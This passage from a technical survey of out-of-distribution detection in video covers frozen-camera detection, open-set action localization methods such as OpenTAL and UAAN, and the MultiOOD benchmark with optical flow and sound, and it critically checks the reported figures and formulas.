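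Memory-based detection also misses a camera stuck on a normal frame. *Memory-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Learning Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Statistical Guarantees* (Yang, Kaur and colleagues, 2024) condenses about 2,000 training frames into 141 representative ones, called memories. The detector measures how far a new frame is from the closest memory in local brightness, contrast and structure, and converts the distance into a p-value. Because neighbouring frames are dependent, it combines the last six p-values using their harmonic mean, which tolerates dependence, rather than Fisher's method. It caught all 74 heavy-rain recordings and raised no alarm on 26 normal ones. It can also show an operator the closest memory and mark the pixels that differ. But the harmonic mean of six equal p-values is that same p-value, so six copies of a normal frame look no more unusual than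 one.

### Autoencoders that see only motion

Optical flow, which can also serve as a second input to a classifier, gives an autoencoder information that single frames lack. Feng, Ng and Easwaran (2021), in *Improving Variational Autoencoder based Out-of-Distribution Detection for Embedded Real-time Applications*, compute six flow fields from seven consecutive frames. One encoder compresses the horizontal motion and another the vertical, each into 12 latent variables. For every variable the encoder outputs a mean μ and a variance σ², and the basic score adds up how far these are from a standard normal distribution:

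s = Σ ½ (μ² + σ² − ln σ² − 1)

They tested it on simulated driving footage from Synthia. The unusual motions included a car cutting in, a crash ahead and emergency braking. With the threshold set to catch 95% of the OOD inputs, 48% of the flow detector's alarms on these motions were correct, compared with 40% and 41% for two autoencoders that score single frames. The gap was much wider on simulated rain, at 96% against 63% and 60%, even though rain is also visible in single frames. This may be because falling rain creates motion all over the picture.

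A longer window helped with unusual motion. Feng and colleagues trained an improved version of the detector on real street footage and tested it on Synthia. With six flow fields, 79% of its alarms were correct, compared with 37% with one.

*Robust Out-of-distribution Motion Detection and Localization in Autonomous CPS* (Feng and Easwaran, 2021) feeds flow-based p-values into the same kind of martingale. In 300 simulated episodes of rain and unusual motion, this method had a false-positive rate of 6.3%, compared with 68.5% for Cai and Koutsoukos's method. Feng and Easwaran tuned each detector's threshold by search, so a bad threshold alone is unlikely to explain the gap. Cai and Koutsoukos's method had raised hardly any false alarms in their own tests, which suggests that a false-alarm rate from one simulated dataset may be a poor predictor of the rate on another.

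A frozen picture has no motion, so every flow field is zero. The encoder receives the same input whatever scene the camera is stuck on, and it returns the same score. With a fixed threshold, a flow autoencoder will detect either every complete freeze or none. The martingale does not change this, since it receives the same p-value repeatedly. Neither flow paper tested a freeze. Zero is close to the middle of the training data's range of flow values, so a score designed to detect unusual motion may well treat a lack of motion as ordinary.

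### Results on replay, skids and weather

Kaur and colleagues built their replay test from 27 clear-day recordings made in CARLA. In each recording, they chose a random frame and repeated it until the end. Two single-frame detectors performed poorly: Cai and Koutsoukos's VAE and a variant, the β-VAE, which scores the compressed code instead of the rebuilt picture. CODiT also outperformed the flow autoencoder.

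This result confirms that single-frame scores are unsuited to detecting a freeze, as their design implies. It is weak evidence that the task needs a method as elaborate as CODiT. The test covers one simulator, one type of fault and 27 recordings, and the comparison omits the simplest alternative, subtracting each frame from the next and looking for zeros.

The skid test is harder because no such shortcut exists. Kaur and colleagues used real recordings, 72 of cars driving straight (34 of them for testing) and 100 of cars drifting. With five p-values per window, CODiT's AUROC was between 85% and 88% with three transformations and 91% with all five, so the additional ways of disturbing the order helped. CODiT also works on data other than video. On sensor records of people walking, it separated patients with neurodegenerative diseases from healthy people with an AUROC of 84%, against 76% for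 a simpler baseline. However, that test included only five healthy people, and the baseline did better for one of the three diseases.

A single frame can be enough to detect a change in weather or light. The figures below are AUROC percentages from Kaur and colleagues, who scored sliding windows of recordings in which the change sets in gradually.

| Change | VAE, single frames | β-VAE, single frames | Flow autoencoder | CODiT |
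|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 52.0 | 41.0 | 86.1 | 99.7 |
| Snow | 53.2 | 97.5 | 95.9 | 96.7 |
| Night | 50.9 | 95.6 | 75.1 | 98.9 |

The β-VAE has no information about motion, yet it gives the best result on snow and comes close to CODiT at night. The near-chance figures for the VAE may be largely due to the test set-up. Yang and colleagues ran the same design on simulated weather and darkness and report 95.5% for fog, 99.0% for snow and 96.4% for darkness. They judged whole recordings, counting one alarm as a detection, and their normal footage included light rain.

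CODiT's weather results are hard to attribute to a temporal cue because fog can disturb the network just by changing how the frames look. Kaur and colleagues also added the weather with software made for editing road images. If the effect varied from one frame to the next, the flicker would be a temporal anomaly that real fog lacks. A driver cannot tell from a CODiT alarm whether the cause is fog or a freeze, though the driver should slow down for fog and restart the camera after a freeze.

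### Stuck or merely stopped

A car waiting at a red light on an empty street produces almost the same video as a frozen camera. The flow is close to zero, and the five transformations leave the clip nearly unchanged, so CODiT's error rises here too. Every red light can raise a false alarm if the calibration recordings contain no stops, but if they contain many, large errors become normal and a real freeze can pass unnoticed. Feng and colleagues' normal footage from Synthia includes stops at junctions, so their detector has the same trade-off. Kaur and colleagues do not report how often the cars in their recordings stood still.

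Exact repetition is a better sign of a stuck camera than lack of motion. Sensor noise makes successive frames from a working camera differ slightly even when nothing in the scene moves, whereas a frozen feed repeats every pixel. This test can fail if heavy compression erases the noise, or in a simulator, which may not produce any. On a vehicle, speedometer readings can resolve these cases, because the camera must be stuck if the picture stays the same while the wheels are turning.

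## Unknown actions in untrimmed video

Comparing pixels is enough to detect a frozen camera, but not a human action absent from a network's training. Researchers study such unknown actions in untrimmed video, or whole recordings in which the actions of interest fill only some stretches. A recording of an athletics meeting might contain a few long jumps, a hammer throw and many minutes of people walking. If training covered the long jump but not the hammer throw, the system should name each jump and mark its start and end, mark the throw as unknown, and ignore the walking.

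*OpenTAL* (Bao, Yu and Kong, 2022) calls this task open-set temporal action localization and claims to be the first to formulate it. *Uncertainty-Guided Appearance-Motion Association Network for Out-of-Distribution Action Detection* (Fang, Easwaran and Genest, 2024) calls the same task out-of-distribution action detection and presents a system named UAAN. Both papers measure how well a predicted interval fits the true one by temporal intersection over union (tIoU), the time the two intervals share divided by the time they cover together. If an action lasts from second 10 to second 20 and the system marks 12 to 22, the tIoU is 8/12, or 0.67.

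Unknown actions are harder to detect in untrimmed video than in trimmed clips because untrimmed video includes the stretches between actions. Localization networks usually assign these stretches to an extra background class. Annotators label only the known actions, so any unknown action in the training videos is also treated as background, and the network learns to ignore some actions it should report.

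### Actions recognised by their surroundings

Static bias is a video network's tendency to recognise actions from things that do not move, such as scenery or objects. UCF-101, a collection of short clips in 101 action classes, encourages this bias. *Why Can't I Dance in the Mall?* (2019) reports that scene features alone identify the right action in 59.7% of the dataset's clips, against 1.0% by chance.

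*Evidential Deep Learning for Open Set Action Recognition* (Bao, Yu and Kong, 2021) introduced DEAR, a detector built partly to counter this bias. A network that recognises surfing by water and sky may fail on a person miming it indoors. It can also accept a new action because the scene is familiar, which is the worse error for a novelty detector. Bao and colleagues trained DEAR on UCF-101 and took unknown actions from HMDB-51, another clip collection. Of these, DEAR most often accepted "shoot ball", usually classifying it as archery. Bao and colleagues attribute this to the large areas of grass in both, which is plausible, but a table of errors cannot establish the cause.

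In *SOAR*, Zhai, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested the role of scenery more directly. They measured how far the setting of each test clip was from the nearest setting in the training data and divided the clips into 20 groups by this distance. AUROC fell as the known clips' scenes became less familiar with the unknown clips held fixed, and rose when they varied the unknown clips instead. Detectors tended to mistake known actions in unfamiliar places for novel ones, and unknown actions in familiar places for known ones. The correlation was above 0.7 for every detector, though the groups may differ in more than scenery.

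DEAR addresses this by training two extra branches that are deliberately poor at capturing motion. One receives the features in shuffled order, and the other processes them without combining information across time. A penalty then pushes the main features to be statistically independent of the features in these branches. On HMDB-51, this debiasing raised AUROC from 77.49% to 79.23%. In a separate test with ten action classes, it raised accuracy on mimed actions from 26.56% to 34.38%. Accuracy on ordinary videos stayed at 91.18%, so even the debiased network lost most of its accuracy when the scenery did not match the action.

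Zhai and colleagues trained their network against a decoder that reconstructs the background from the network's features and a classifier that predicts the scene. This weakened the link between scene familiarity and AUROC by about a third for known actions and by nearly half for unknown ones. Removing the background would still leave static cues in the foreground. *Mitigating and Evaluating Static Bias of Action Representations* (2022) tests for these with clips whose foreground cues conflict, such as golf driving combined with a static image of tennis.

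Published comparisons of these detectors are less reliable than they appear. According to Zhai and colleagues, the DEAR paper computed AUROC after turning each score into a yes or no, so its figures describe one threshold instead of all of them. They repeated the comparison with raw scores. With unknown clips from MiT-v2, a larger collection, DEAR reached 93.52% and Monte Carlo dropout, an older method that repeats each prediction with random parts of the network switched off and measures the disagreement, reached 93.66%. In the original paper, DEAR had led 81.54% to 79.14%. In the repeated comparison, DEAR still led by one point on HMDB-51.

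The softmax results, 79.94% in the DEAR paper and 44.47% in the repeat, are harder to reconcile. An AUROC taken at one threshold is the average of the share of unknown clips caught and the share of known clips accepted. If that average is 79.94%, the AUROC over all thresholds must be at least 59.9%, which is above 44.47%. The two results therefore cannot be the same score computed from the same outputs, and a large win over "softmax" may partly reflect how the baseline was implemented. The DEAR tests also kept any classes that UCF-101 shares with the other collections, so a few "unknown" clips may show known actions.

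### Scoring by the amount of evidence

DEAR, SOAR and OpenTAL all use evidential uncertainty as the OOD score. The last layer of the network gives each of the K known classes an amount of evidence eₖ, which is zero or more, and the rest follows from it:

αₖ = eₖ + 1,  S = Σ αₖ,  pₖ = αₖ / S,  u = K / S

The αₖ are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which describes how likely each possible set of class probabilities is. More evidence makes this distribution narrower. With 15 known classes and no evidence for any, S is 15 and the uncertainty u is 1. If one class then receives 45 units of evidence, S is 60, u falls to 0.25, and the probability of that class is 46/60, or 0.77. Splitting the 45 units evenly between two classes gives the same u, even though the two classes are then equally probable, because u depends only on the total amount of evidence.

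In OpenTAL, the evidence is the exponential of the logit, eₖ = exp(lₖ). That makes the uncertainty a function of the energy score E used on still images:

u = K / (K + exp(−E))

u always increases with the energy, so on the same logits the two scores rank every input identically and have the same AUROC. Any advantage OpenTAL has over an energy detector must therefore come from its network and training.

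### OpenTAL: first whether, then which

OpenTAL separates unknown actions from background with another output, the actionness a, a number from 0 to 1 for how likely a proposed interval is to contain any action at all. Known actions serve as positive examples in training. The remaining proposals have no label and may hide unknown actions, so OpenTAL takes only those with the lowest actionness as examples of background, normally as many as there are positives. At test time it applies a simple rule:

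- If a is below 0.5, the interval is background.
- If a is above 0.5 and u is above a threshold, it is an unknown action.
- If a is above 0.5 and u is at or below the threshold, it is the known action with the highest probability.

During training, OpenTAL also gives more weight to examples that strongly influence the network's parameters. It calibrates the uncertainty u by each proposal's overlap with labelled actions, raising u for proposals that fit none and lowering it for those that fit one well.

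Bao and colleagues tested the system on THUMOS14, a set of 200 training and 212 test videos covering 20 sports. They picked five sports at random as unknown, trained on the other fifteen, and averaged the results over three such splits. Their AUROC covers only proposals that match a true action, so it does not penalize the system for missing an unknown action entirely or for raising a false alarm on empty background. AUROC also ignores whether the system names the known actions correctly, so they introduced the open-set detection rate (OSDR). OSDR is the area under a curve that plots the share of localized known actions that the system both accepts and names correctly against the share of localized unknown actions that it wrongly accepts. A system that separated known from unknown actions perfectly but named only 60% of the known ones correctly would have an AUROC of 100% and an OSDR of 60%.

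| OpenTAL on THUMOS14, tIoU above 0.3 | AUROC | OSDR |
|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 78.33 | 42.91 |
| Without actionness | 58.12 | 37.89 |
| Without overlap calibration | 62.73 | 39.39 |
| Without reweighting of examples | 76.41 | 12.10 |

Actionness accounts for 20 points of AUROC. Without reweighting, the system still separates known from unknown actions fairly well but classifies few of the known ones correctly, which shows up only in the OSDR.

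The overlap calibration may make the test easier than it appears. It raises u on every training proposal that matches no labelled action, and some of those proposals could show the sports that the system must later reject. This cannot explain the whole result, because AUROC was higher (82.97% at a tIoU threshold of 0.5) when the unknown actions came from ActivityNet1.3, which was not used to train the localizer. But those videos may differ from THUMOS14 in filming and scenery, which can make them easier to reject.

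### UAAN: jumpers, bars and sandpits

Static objects can also help distinguish two actions. Fang and colleagues give the example of the high jump and the long jump. The motions are similar enough to confuse a system that relies on motion alone, but the high jump has a bar and the long jump has a sandpit. Their tests include this case, since two of the three THUMOS14 splits treat the high jump as known and the long jump as unknown, but they do not report how often UAAN distinguishes the two.

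They overstate the contrast with earlier systems, which they describe as relying only on motion. OpenTAL takes ordinary colour video as input, in which the bar and the sandpit are visible. The sandpit distinguishes the long jump from the high jump, but it would also make an unfamiliar triple jump look like a long jump. DEAR tries to suppress this kind of cue.

UAAN describes each object twice. An object detector, Faster R-CNN, finds S objects in each of T frames and supplies features for their appearance. I3D, a video network, supplies motion features for the same boxes. UAAN adds the position of the box, the frame number and a summary of the surrounding frame or clip. It then builds one graph for appearance and one for motion, in which every object in every frame is a node. The strength of the links is

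A = softmax((F W₁)(F W₂)ᵀ)

where F holds the features of all nodes and W₁ and W₂ are learned matrices. Two rounds of graph convolution add to each node a mixture of the features of the nodes it is strongly linked to, so the features of the jumper come to include information about the bar. Linking everything to everything is expensive. Sixteen frames with ten objects each make 160 nodes and 25,600 link strengths per graph, and four times as many frames need sixteen times as many.

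An attention step combines the two graphs. Attention replaces an item with a weighted average of others and gives more weight to those that match it better:

Att(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q holds the items to update, K holds the features they are matched against, V holds the features to average, and d is the length of a feature vector. UAAN stacks the nodes of both graphs and runs three parallel updates on them, one from the appearance features, one from the motion features and one from both. It then averages the three results into one feature vector per frame. UAAN therefore merges appearance and motion before making a prediction, whereas the methods in the next section look for disagreement between separate predictions from video and flow.

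UAAN learns actionness by comparing pairs of frames. Training makes the features of two frames more similar if both show action or both show background, and less similar otherwise. UAAN uses the same decision rule as OpenTAL, and it did best with thresholds of 0.5 for actionness and 0.6 for uncertainty.

### Belief, disbelief and uncertainty

UAAN keeps separate evidence for and against each known action. The positive evidence α and the negative evidence β are both at least 1, and they are the parameters of a Beta distribution over the probability that the action is present. Zhao, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Open Set Action Recognition via Multi-Label Evidential Learning*, had used this form for scenes in which one person may do several things at once, so that the class probabilities need not add up to 1. The evidence for each action gives three quantities:

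belief = (α − 1) / (α + β)

disbelief = (β − 1) / (α + β)

uncertainty = 2 / (α + β)

These formulas correct a mistake in the paper. Fang and colleagues state that the three quantities add up to 1, but they subtract 2 instead of 1 in the first two. The printed versions add up to 1 − 2/(α + β) and give a belief of −0.5 when there is no evidence. Zhao and colleagues make the same mistake by setting a constant called the base rate to 1, when it must be one half for the quantities to add up to 1. The mistake does not affect the decision rule, because the uncertainty is the same in both versions.

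| Invented case | α | β | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong evidence for the action | 19 | 1 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Hardly any evidence | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| Strong evidence against it | 1 | 19 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

If actionness is high enough, the rule accepts the confident case in the top row as a known action, because its uncertainty of 0.10 is below 0.6, and reports the case with hardly any evidence as an OOD action. The bottom row shows a weakness of this rule: an unknown action might produce strong evidence against every known class, so its uncertainty would be low for all of them. A rule that uses only uncertainty would accept it as known, even though the system assigns little belief to any known action. Fang and colleagues do not explain how they combine the uncertainties of the separate classes into one score. Zhao and colleagues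 also define novelty scores based on belief, which would catch this case.

### Results on THUMOS14 and ActivityNet

The table gives percentages from Fang and colleagues. AUROC and OSDR are averages over several tIoU thresholds, and FAR@95 is measured at a tIoU of 0.3. OpenMax is an image method that uses extreme-value statistics to add an "unknown" class to the softmax output.

| Method | AUROC, THUMOS14 | AUROC, ActivityNet1.3 | OSDR, THUMOS14 | FAR@95, THUMOS14 |
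|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 56.16 | 57.77 | 27.61 | 85.58 |
| OpenMax | 52.38 | 51.59 | 16.45 | 90.34 |
| "DEAR" | 65.29 | 65.69 | 39.43 | 81.42 |
| OpenTAL | 79.18 | 83.22 | 49.57 | 70.96 |
| UAAN | 80.85 | 83.51 | 51.14 | 69.43 |

The row labelled "DEAR" matches figures that Bao and colleagues had published for plain evidential learning, without DEAR's debiasing. It therefore provides no evidence about whether debiasing helps in untrimmed video.

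UAAN's lead over OpenTAL is small. Its AUROC values on THUMOS14 at the five tIoU thresholds are 80.25, 80.47, 80.72, 80.13 and 80.68, which average 80.45, not the printed 80.85. That reduces the lead from 1.7 points to 1.3. On ActivityNet1.3 the lead is 0.3 points. Fang and colleagues do not report how much their results vary between splits, although the ROC curves in the OpenTAL paper varied much more between splits than between tIoU thresholds. UAAN also uses optical flow and an object detector, while OpenTAL uses only colour video. The extra input could explain a gain of this size even if the graphs contributed nothing.

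FAR@95 is another name for FPR95, and the OpenTAL paper does not state which class it treats as positive. The AUPR offers a clue, because at chance level it equals the share of positives. The softmax score ranks only slightly better than chance, and its AUPR on THUMOS14 is 32%. This is consistent with unknown actions being the positive class, since they make up five of the twenty sports. If FAR@95 follows the same convention, UAAN has to reject 69% of known actions to catch 95% of unknown ones. Softmax would have to reject 86% and a random score 95%, so none of the three would be usable at that setting.

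The ablations support UAAN's design less than they seem to. At a tIoU of 0.3, the full system's AUROC is 80.25%. Removing the object graphs lowers it to 75.88%, removing the attention step lowers it to 74.08%, and removing the uncertainty-guided detection lowers it to 74.43%. All three reduced versions do worse than OpenTAL, which reaches 78.33% without object graphs or flow. The parts may work only in combination, or the reduced versions may be poorly tuned. The central claim, that detecting unknown actions requires both appearance and motion, remains untested because no version removes only the appearance branch or only the motion branch.

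### No image detector in the table

Fang and colleagues motivate UAAN by arguing that existing OOD methods work on static images and cannot handle video. *Advancing Out-of-Distribution Detection Across Diverse Scenarios* (Fang, 2026), a thesis summary, again lists the move from static images to video streams among four practical challenges, along with the domain shifts and class imbalance covered in the section on unequal classes. The table doesn't include an image detector, so it cannot show how much accuracy one loses on video. Its softmax row applies an image score to the output of a localization network built on the video network I3D.

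A network that processes one frame at a time might do worse than 56%, or it might do fairly well, since a billiard table and a pole-vault runway are easy to tell apart in a single picture. Finding out would require running an image network on every frame, pooling its scores over the same proposals and comparing the result with the video network's, with the same score, known sports and tIoU threshold.

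The OpenTAL paper gives better evidence about the scores themselves, because Bao and colleagues changed only the scoring formula on the same trained network. One minus the highest class probability gave an AUROC of 59.50%, while the evidential uncertainty gave 78.33%. That uncertainty ranks proposals exactly as the energy score would, so a formula designed for still images gained nearly 19 points over softmax on video features. Softmax's failure here therefore does not show that image scores fail in general. Training probably favoured the uncertainty, because the overlap calibration acts on it directly, so the gap could be smaller on an ordinary video network.

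### Few examples, new names and skeletons

Recent work on open-vocabulary localization requires the system to name new actions instead of labeling them all "unknown". *MGCA-Net* (2025) finds intervals that contain any action, separates familiar actions from novel ones, and uses a model trained on images and text to match the novel ones to action names. A name is more useful to an operator than "unknown", but the system still needs a rule for rejecting actions that match none of the available names.

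*A Baseline Study and Benchmark for Few-Shot Open-Set Action Recognition* (2026) covers systems that, in each test, learn some actions from a few labelled clips and have to reject clips of all others. An action counts as unknown if it is absent from the current examples, so it can be known in one test and unknown in the next. Scores from this benchmark are therefore not comparable with those from THUMOS14, where the known sports stay fixed after training.

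*Towards Open-World Human Action Segmentation Using Graph Convolutional Networks* (2025) divides its evaluation into three levels. The easiest contains only known actions, the middle one mixes known and unknown actions and gives all the unknown ones a single label, and the hardest contains only unknown actions, which the system has to tell apart. One of its datasets, Bimacs, has 540 recordings of two-handed tasks such as pouring milk while stirring cereal, and three of its 14 action classes are treated as unknown. The method reduces the recordings to graphs of 12 points for human joints and 14 for object centres. These graphs leave out backgrounds such as grass or a kitchen wall, which removes the most obvious source of scene bias before training begins. However, the method depends on whatever detects the joints and objects, so an unfamiliar tool that the detector misses will also be missing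 from the graph.

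## Image scores tested on video clips with optical flow

For the MultiOOD benchmark, Dong and colleagues ran several image scores on the same video networks and trimmed clips. Each clip shows one labelled action, so the detector doesn't have to find where the action starts and ends. None of the detectors works frame by frame, so the results are about the scoring formulas rather than the limits of single frames.

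### Five collections of clips

| Collection | Clips | Content |
|---|---|---|
| UCF101 | 13,320 | 101 actions from YouTube |
| HMDB51 | 6,766 | 51 actions from films and YouTube |
| Kinetics-600 (subset) | 57,205 | 229 actions from YouTube |
| EPIC-Kitchens (subset) | 4,871 | 8 actions, filmed from the cook's viewpoint |
| HAC | 3,381 | 7 actions by people, animals and cartoon figures |

In the near-OOD tests, Dong and colleagues split the classes of one collection into known and unknown actions. In the far-OOD tests, they train on HMDB51 or Kinetics-600 and take the unknown actions from the other collections, after removing overlapping classes.

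An action counts as "unknown" here if it is absent from the final stage of training. The video and flow networks start from weights trained on Kinetics-400, an earlier version of Kinetics-600 with many of the same actions, so they may have already learned to recognise some of the actions that the detector must later reject. This probably makes those actions easier to separate from the known ones than unfamiliar actions would be, though no experiment in the benchmark measures the effect.

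### The same scores, from 98% to below chance

The table gives AUROC percentages for the near-OOD tests, using video and flow together and ordinary training.

| | UCF101 | HMDB51 | Kinetics-600 | EPIC-Kitchens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known / unknown classes | 50 / 51 | 25 / 26 | 129 / 100 | 4 / 4 |
| Accuracy on known actions | 99.22 | 89.32 | 80.11 | 71.46 |
| Maximum softmax probability | 95.73 | 87.74 | 76.16 | 67.59 |
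| Energy | 96.06 | 87.46 | 75.49 | 68.29 |
| Mahalanobis | 97.14 | 85.28 | 35.83 | 42.99 |
| Nearest neighbour | 96.93 | 88.46 | 74.64 | 63.60 |
| ViM | 97.66 | 88.06 | 75.47 | 65.60 |

The dataset matters far more than the choice of score. Excluding Mahalanobis, the scores differ by less than five points on any one dataset, while each score drops at least 27 points from UCF101 to EPIC-Kitchens. Even 76% is a weak result in practice. With a threshold that accepts 95% of known actions, the softmax detector also accepts 64% of the unknown actions in Kinetics-600.

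Dong and colleagues note that detectors do better with HMDB51 as the known collection than with Kinetics-600, and compare this to image tests, where detectors do better with fewer classes. But EPIC-Kitchens has only four known classes and gives the worst softmax result. Accuracy on the known actions matches the results better than class count does, since it puts the four datasets in the same order as the softmax AUROC. Accuracy and AUROC also fall together within Kinetics-600 when the network receives flow and sound but no video, to 56% accuracy and 65% energy AUROC. This is probably because a network that confuses known actions with each other gives them low top probabilities, similar to those of unknown actions.

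These results give little support to the idea that image scores lose accuracy just because the input is video. On Kinetics-600, the AUROCs for softmax and energy are within half a point of those from Zhang and colleagues' test on hard ImageNet images, and nearest neighbour and ViM do slightly better on the clips than on the images. The two tests differ in classes, networks and difficulty, so the close match is partly coincidence.

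Mahalanobis is the exception, with an AUROC of 35.83%, which means that unknown actions usually lie closer to a known class mean than known actions do. One possible reason is that unfamiliar clips activate the network weakly, which leaves their features near the centre of the feature space. Distance-based scores can do better than this. *Modality-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection for Multi-Modal Action Recognition* (Doorenbos, Vu and colleagues, 2026) also uses a Mahalanobis distance, but normalises the features, measures from the overall mean and keeps only the directions in which known clips hardly vary. On Kinetics-600 this version accepts 71.6% of unknown actions at the 95% threshold, against 93.5% for the standard formula in MultiOOD. The networks were trained differently, so the formula may not account for the whole gain.

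### What optical flow adds

Dong and colleagues also trained networks on video or flow alone. These are the AUROC percentages on the near-OOD split of HMDB51.

| Score | Video only | Flow only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 84.39 | 72.97 | 87.74 |
| Energy | 83.14 | 75.51 | 87.46 |
| Mahalanobis | 81.25 | 59.38 | 85.28 |

Flow alone is much weaker than video, but adding it to video improves all three scores by three to four points. The gain looks larger in FPR95, where the share of unknown actions accepted falls from 60.78% to 44.66% for softmax.

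Part of this gain may come from having a second network, whatever its input. Two networks trained separately on video make partly different errors, and combining them often helps. The benchmark doesn't test such a pair, so it can't show how much of the improvement is due to motion.

Combining two scores on video alone works almost as well as adding flow. A weighted sum of softmax and Mahalanobis accepts 41.61% of unknown actions, fewer than softmax on both inputs, although its AUROC is slightly lower at 86.44%. Dong and colleagues tried nine weights and reported the best, so these figures are optimistic. Still, a system that lacks the compute for flow may recover much of the benefit by using its video features better.

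### When video and flow disagree

The cue that gives MultiOOD its main idea is disagreement. Besides the classifier that receives the joined features, the system has one classifier for video and one for flow. On a known action both have learned the right answer. On an unknown action each has to guess from what it receives, and the guesses often differ. Dong and colleagues call this modality prediction discrepancy and measure it by the L1 distance between the two lists of probabilities:

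d = Σᵢ |pᵢ(video) − pᵢ(flow)|

The distance is 0 when the lists are identical and 2 when no class has a nonzero probability in both. On HMDB51 it averages 0.63 for known actions and 1.42 for unknown ones. The invented example below has three known classes: running, drinking and waving.

| Clip | Video: run, drink, wave | Flow: run, drink, wave | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drinking (known) | 0.05, 0.90, 0.05 | 0.10, 0.75, 0.15 | 0.30 |
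| Brushing teeth (unknown) | 0.05, 0.85, 0.10 | 0.10, 0.10, 0.80 | 1.50 |
| Eating soup (unknown) | 0.05, 0.90, 0.05 | 0.10, 0.80, 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Drinking, shaky camera (known) | 0.05, 0.90, 0.05 | 0.40, 0.30, 0.30 | 1.20 |

A person brushing their teeth has an object at the mouth, which suggests drinking, and a hand moving from side to side, which suggests waving. The distance detects this conflict, but it misses a person eating soup, because eating soup resembles drinking in both appearance and motion. It also raises a false alarm when camera shake corrupts the optical flow.

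Dong and colleagues report that OOD detection is better on datasets with a larger gap between known and unknown distances. With so few datasets, this is weak evidence that disagreement improves detection. A network that classifies known actions well will have both small distances on them and good OOD scores.

Doorenbos and colleagues used the distance itself as the OOD score and found it weak, even on networks trained to disagree. Their explanation starts with the classifier on the joined features, whose logits on known HMDB51 clips are almost exactly a weighted sum of the video and flow logits, with a correlation of 0.998. This also suggests why disagreement adds little to an ordinary score. If the joint classifier averaged the two lists for the toothbrushing clip, its top probability would be only 0.475, and the softmax score would already flag the clip.

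Doorenbos and colleagues therefore look for clips where this weighted sum is inaccurate. For each class, they fit two weights and a constant on held-out known clips, then predict the joint logits from the separate ones. The score is the distance between the predicted and actual probabilities. On Kinetics-600, this score lowers FPR95 by 9.9 points compared with plain disagreement in the near-OOD test, and by 16.0 points when the unknown actions come from HMDB51.

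### Agree-to-Disagree and NP-Mix

Dong and colleagues use disagreement only in training. Their method, Agree-to-Disagree (A2D), trains the video and flow classifiers to agree on the correct class and to differ on the rest. It removes the correct class from both lists of probabilities and rewards a large Hellinger distance between what remains:

D = √(½ Σᵢ (√pᵢ − √qᵢ)²)

In the first row of the example, the lists without "drink" are 0.05, 0.05 for video and 0.10, 0.15 for flow, and D is 0.13. If all of video's remaining probability were on running (0.10, 0) and all of flow's were on waving (0, 0.25), D would rise to 0.42, with the probability of drinking unchanged. An unknown action has no correct class for both to predict, so the hope is that their predictions will then conflict.

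The paper does not mention rescaling the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. Without rescaling, two classifiers that both give the correct class a probability of 0.99 can reach a distance of at most 0.10. The reward then also favours lower confidence in the correct class, which works against the main training objective.

NP-Mix supplies artificial unknowns. It computes the mean features of each class, picks one of the two classes closest to it, draws one clip from each of the two classes and mixes their features:

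Z = λZ₁ + (1 − λ)Z₂

It draws λ from a Beta(10, 10) distribution, which puts about 95% of the values between 0.29 and 0.71, so a mixture of drinking and eating, for example, usually lies well between the two classes and belongs to neither. Training then rewards the video and flow predictions for differing on the mixture and for spreading their probabilities evenly. These aims conflict because two perfectly even predictions are identical, so the result is a compromise.

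The table shows the share of unknown actions accepted in the near-OOD tests (FPR95, lower is better).

| Score and training | UCF101 | HMDB51 | Kinetics-600 | EPIC-Kitchens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, ordinary | 22.14 | 44.66 | 64.08 | 76.31 |
| Softmax, A2D | 7.09 | 38.78 | 63.04 | 66.23 |
| Softmax, A2D and NP-Mix | 7.96 | 33.99 | 62.91 | 67.16 |
| Nearest neighbour, ordinary | 15.63 | 42.92 | 68.67 | 75.93 |
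| Nearest neighbour, A2D | 7.48 | 33.33 | 65.71 | 72.39 |
| Nearest neighbour, A2D and NP-Mix | 12.04 | 33.77 | 66.81 | 71.27 |

A2D helps in every column, but on Kinetics-600, which has the most classes, softmax improves by only one point. NP-Mix is less reliable, and with nearest neighbour on UCF101 it undoes more than half of A2D's gain. Among the other scores, A2D worsens Mahalanobis's FPR95 on HMDB51 from 40.31% to 44.88%. A2D's largest AUROC gain is nearly 15 points, for Mahalanobis on Kinetics-600, but this only brings that score up to chance.

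Training on both video and flow also helps when flow is missing at test time. With the energy score on HMDB51, the video classifier of a network trained with A2D and NP-Mix has an AUROC of 86.48%, compared with 83.14% for a network trained on video alone. The full system reaches 88.91%, so more than half of the improvement remains without computing flow on live footage.

*Extremely Simple Multimodal Outlier Synthesis for Out-of-Distribution Detection and Segmentation*, by Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025), replaces NP-Mix with a simpler method that swaps randomly chosen features between video and flow. It makes outliers about ten times faster in the detection task. But its average AUROC in the far-OOD tests with HMDB51 as the known dataset is 94.2%, below the 96.8% that Dong and colleagues had reached with ViM.

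### Adding sound

Sound can distinguish actions that look alike, such as turning a tap on and reaching past it. Among the near-OOD tests, only Kinetics-600 and EPIC-Kitchens include sound. These AUROC percentages from Dong and colleagues are for EPIC-Kitchens with ordinary training.

| Score | Video and flow | Video and sound | Video, flow and sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 68.29 | 73.58 | 72.39 |
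| Nearest neighbour | 63.60 | 31.97 | 60.56 |
| ViM | 65.60 | 37.10 | 59.03 |

Adding sound improves Energy but worsens nearest neighbour and ViM, which fall far below chance when flow is left out. This is probably because the scores use the features differently. Energy depends on the last layer, which learns how much weight to give the sound. Nearest neighbour compares the joined feature vectors directly, so a part with larger numbers dominates the distance even if it carries little information about the action. If the sound features had three times the norm of the video features, they would make up 90% of the joined vector's squared norm. ViM also uses the raw features, along with the logits. Scaling each input's features separately before joining them would test this explanation.

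On Kinetics-600, adding sound to video and optical flow raises ViM's result by about one percentage point but lowers nearest neighbour's from 74.64% to 65.97%. An engineer who adds sound to a detector therefore has to choose the score again.

### Unknown action or unfamiliar dataset

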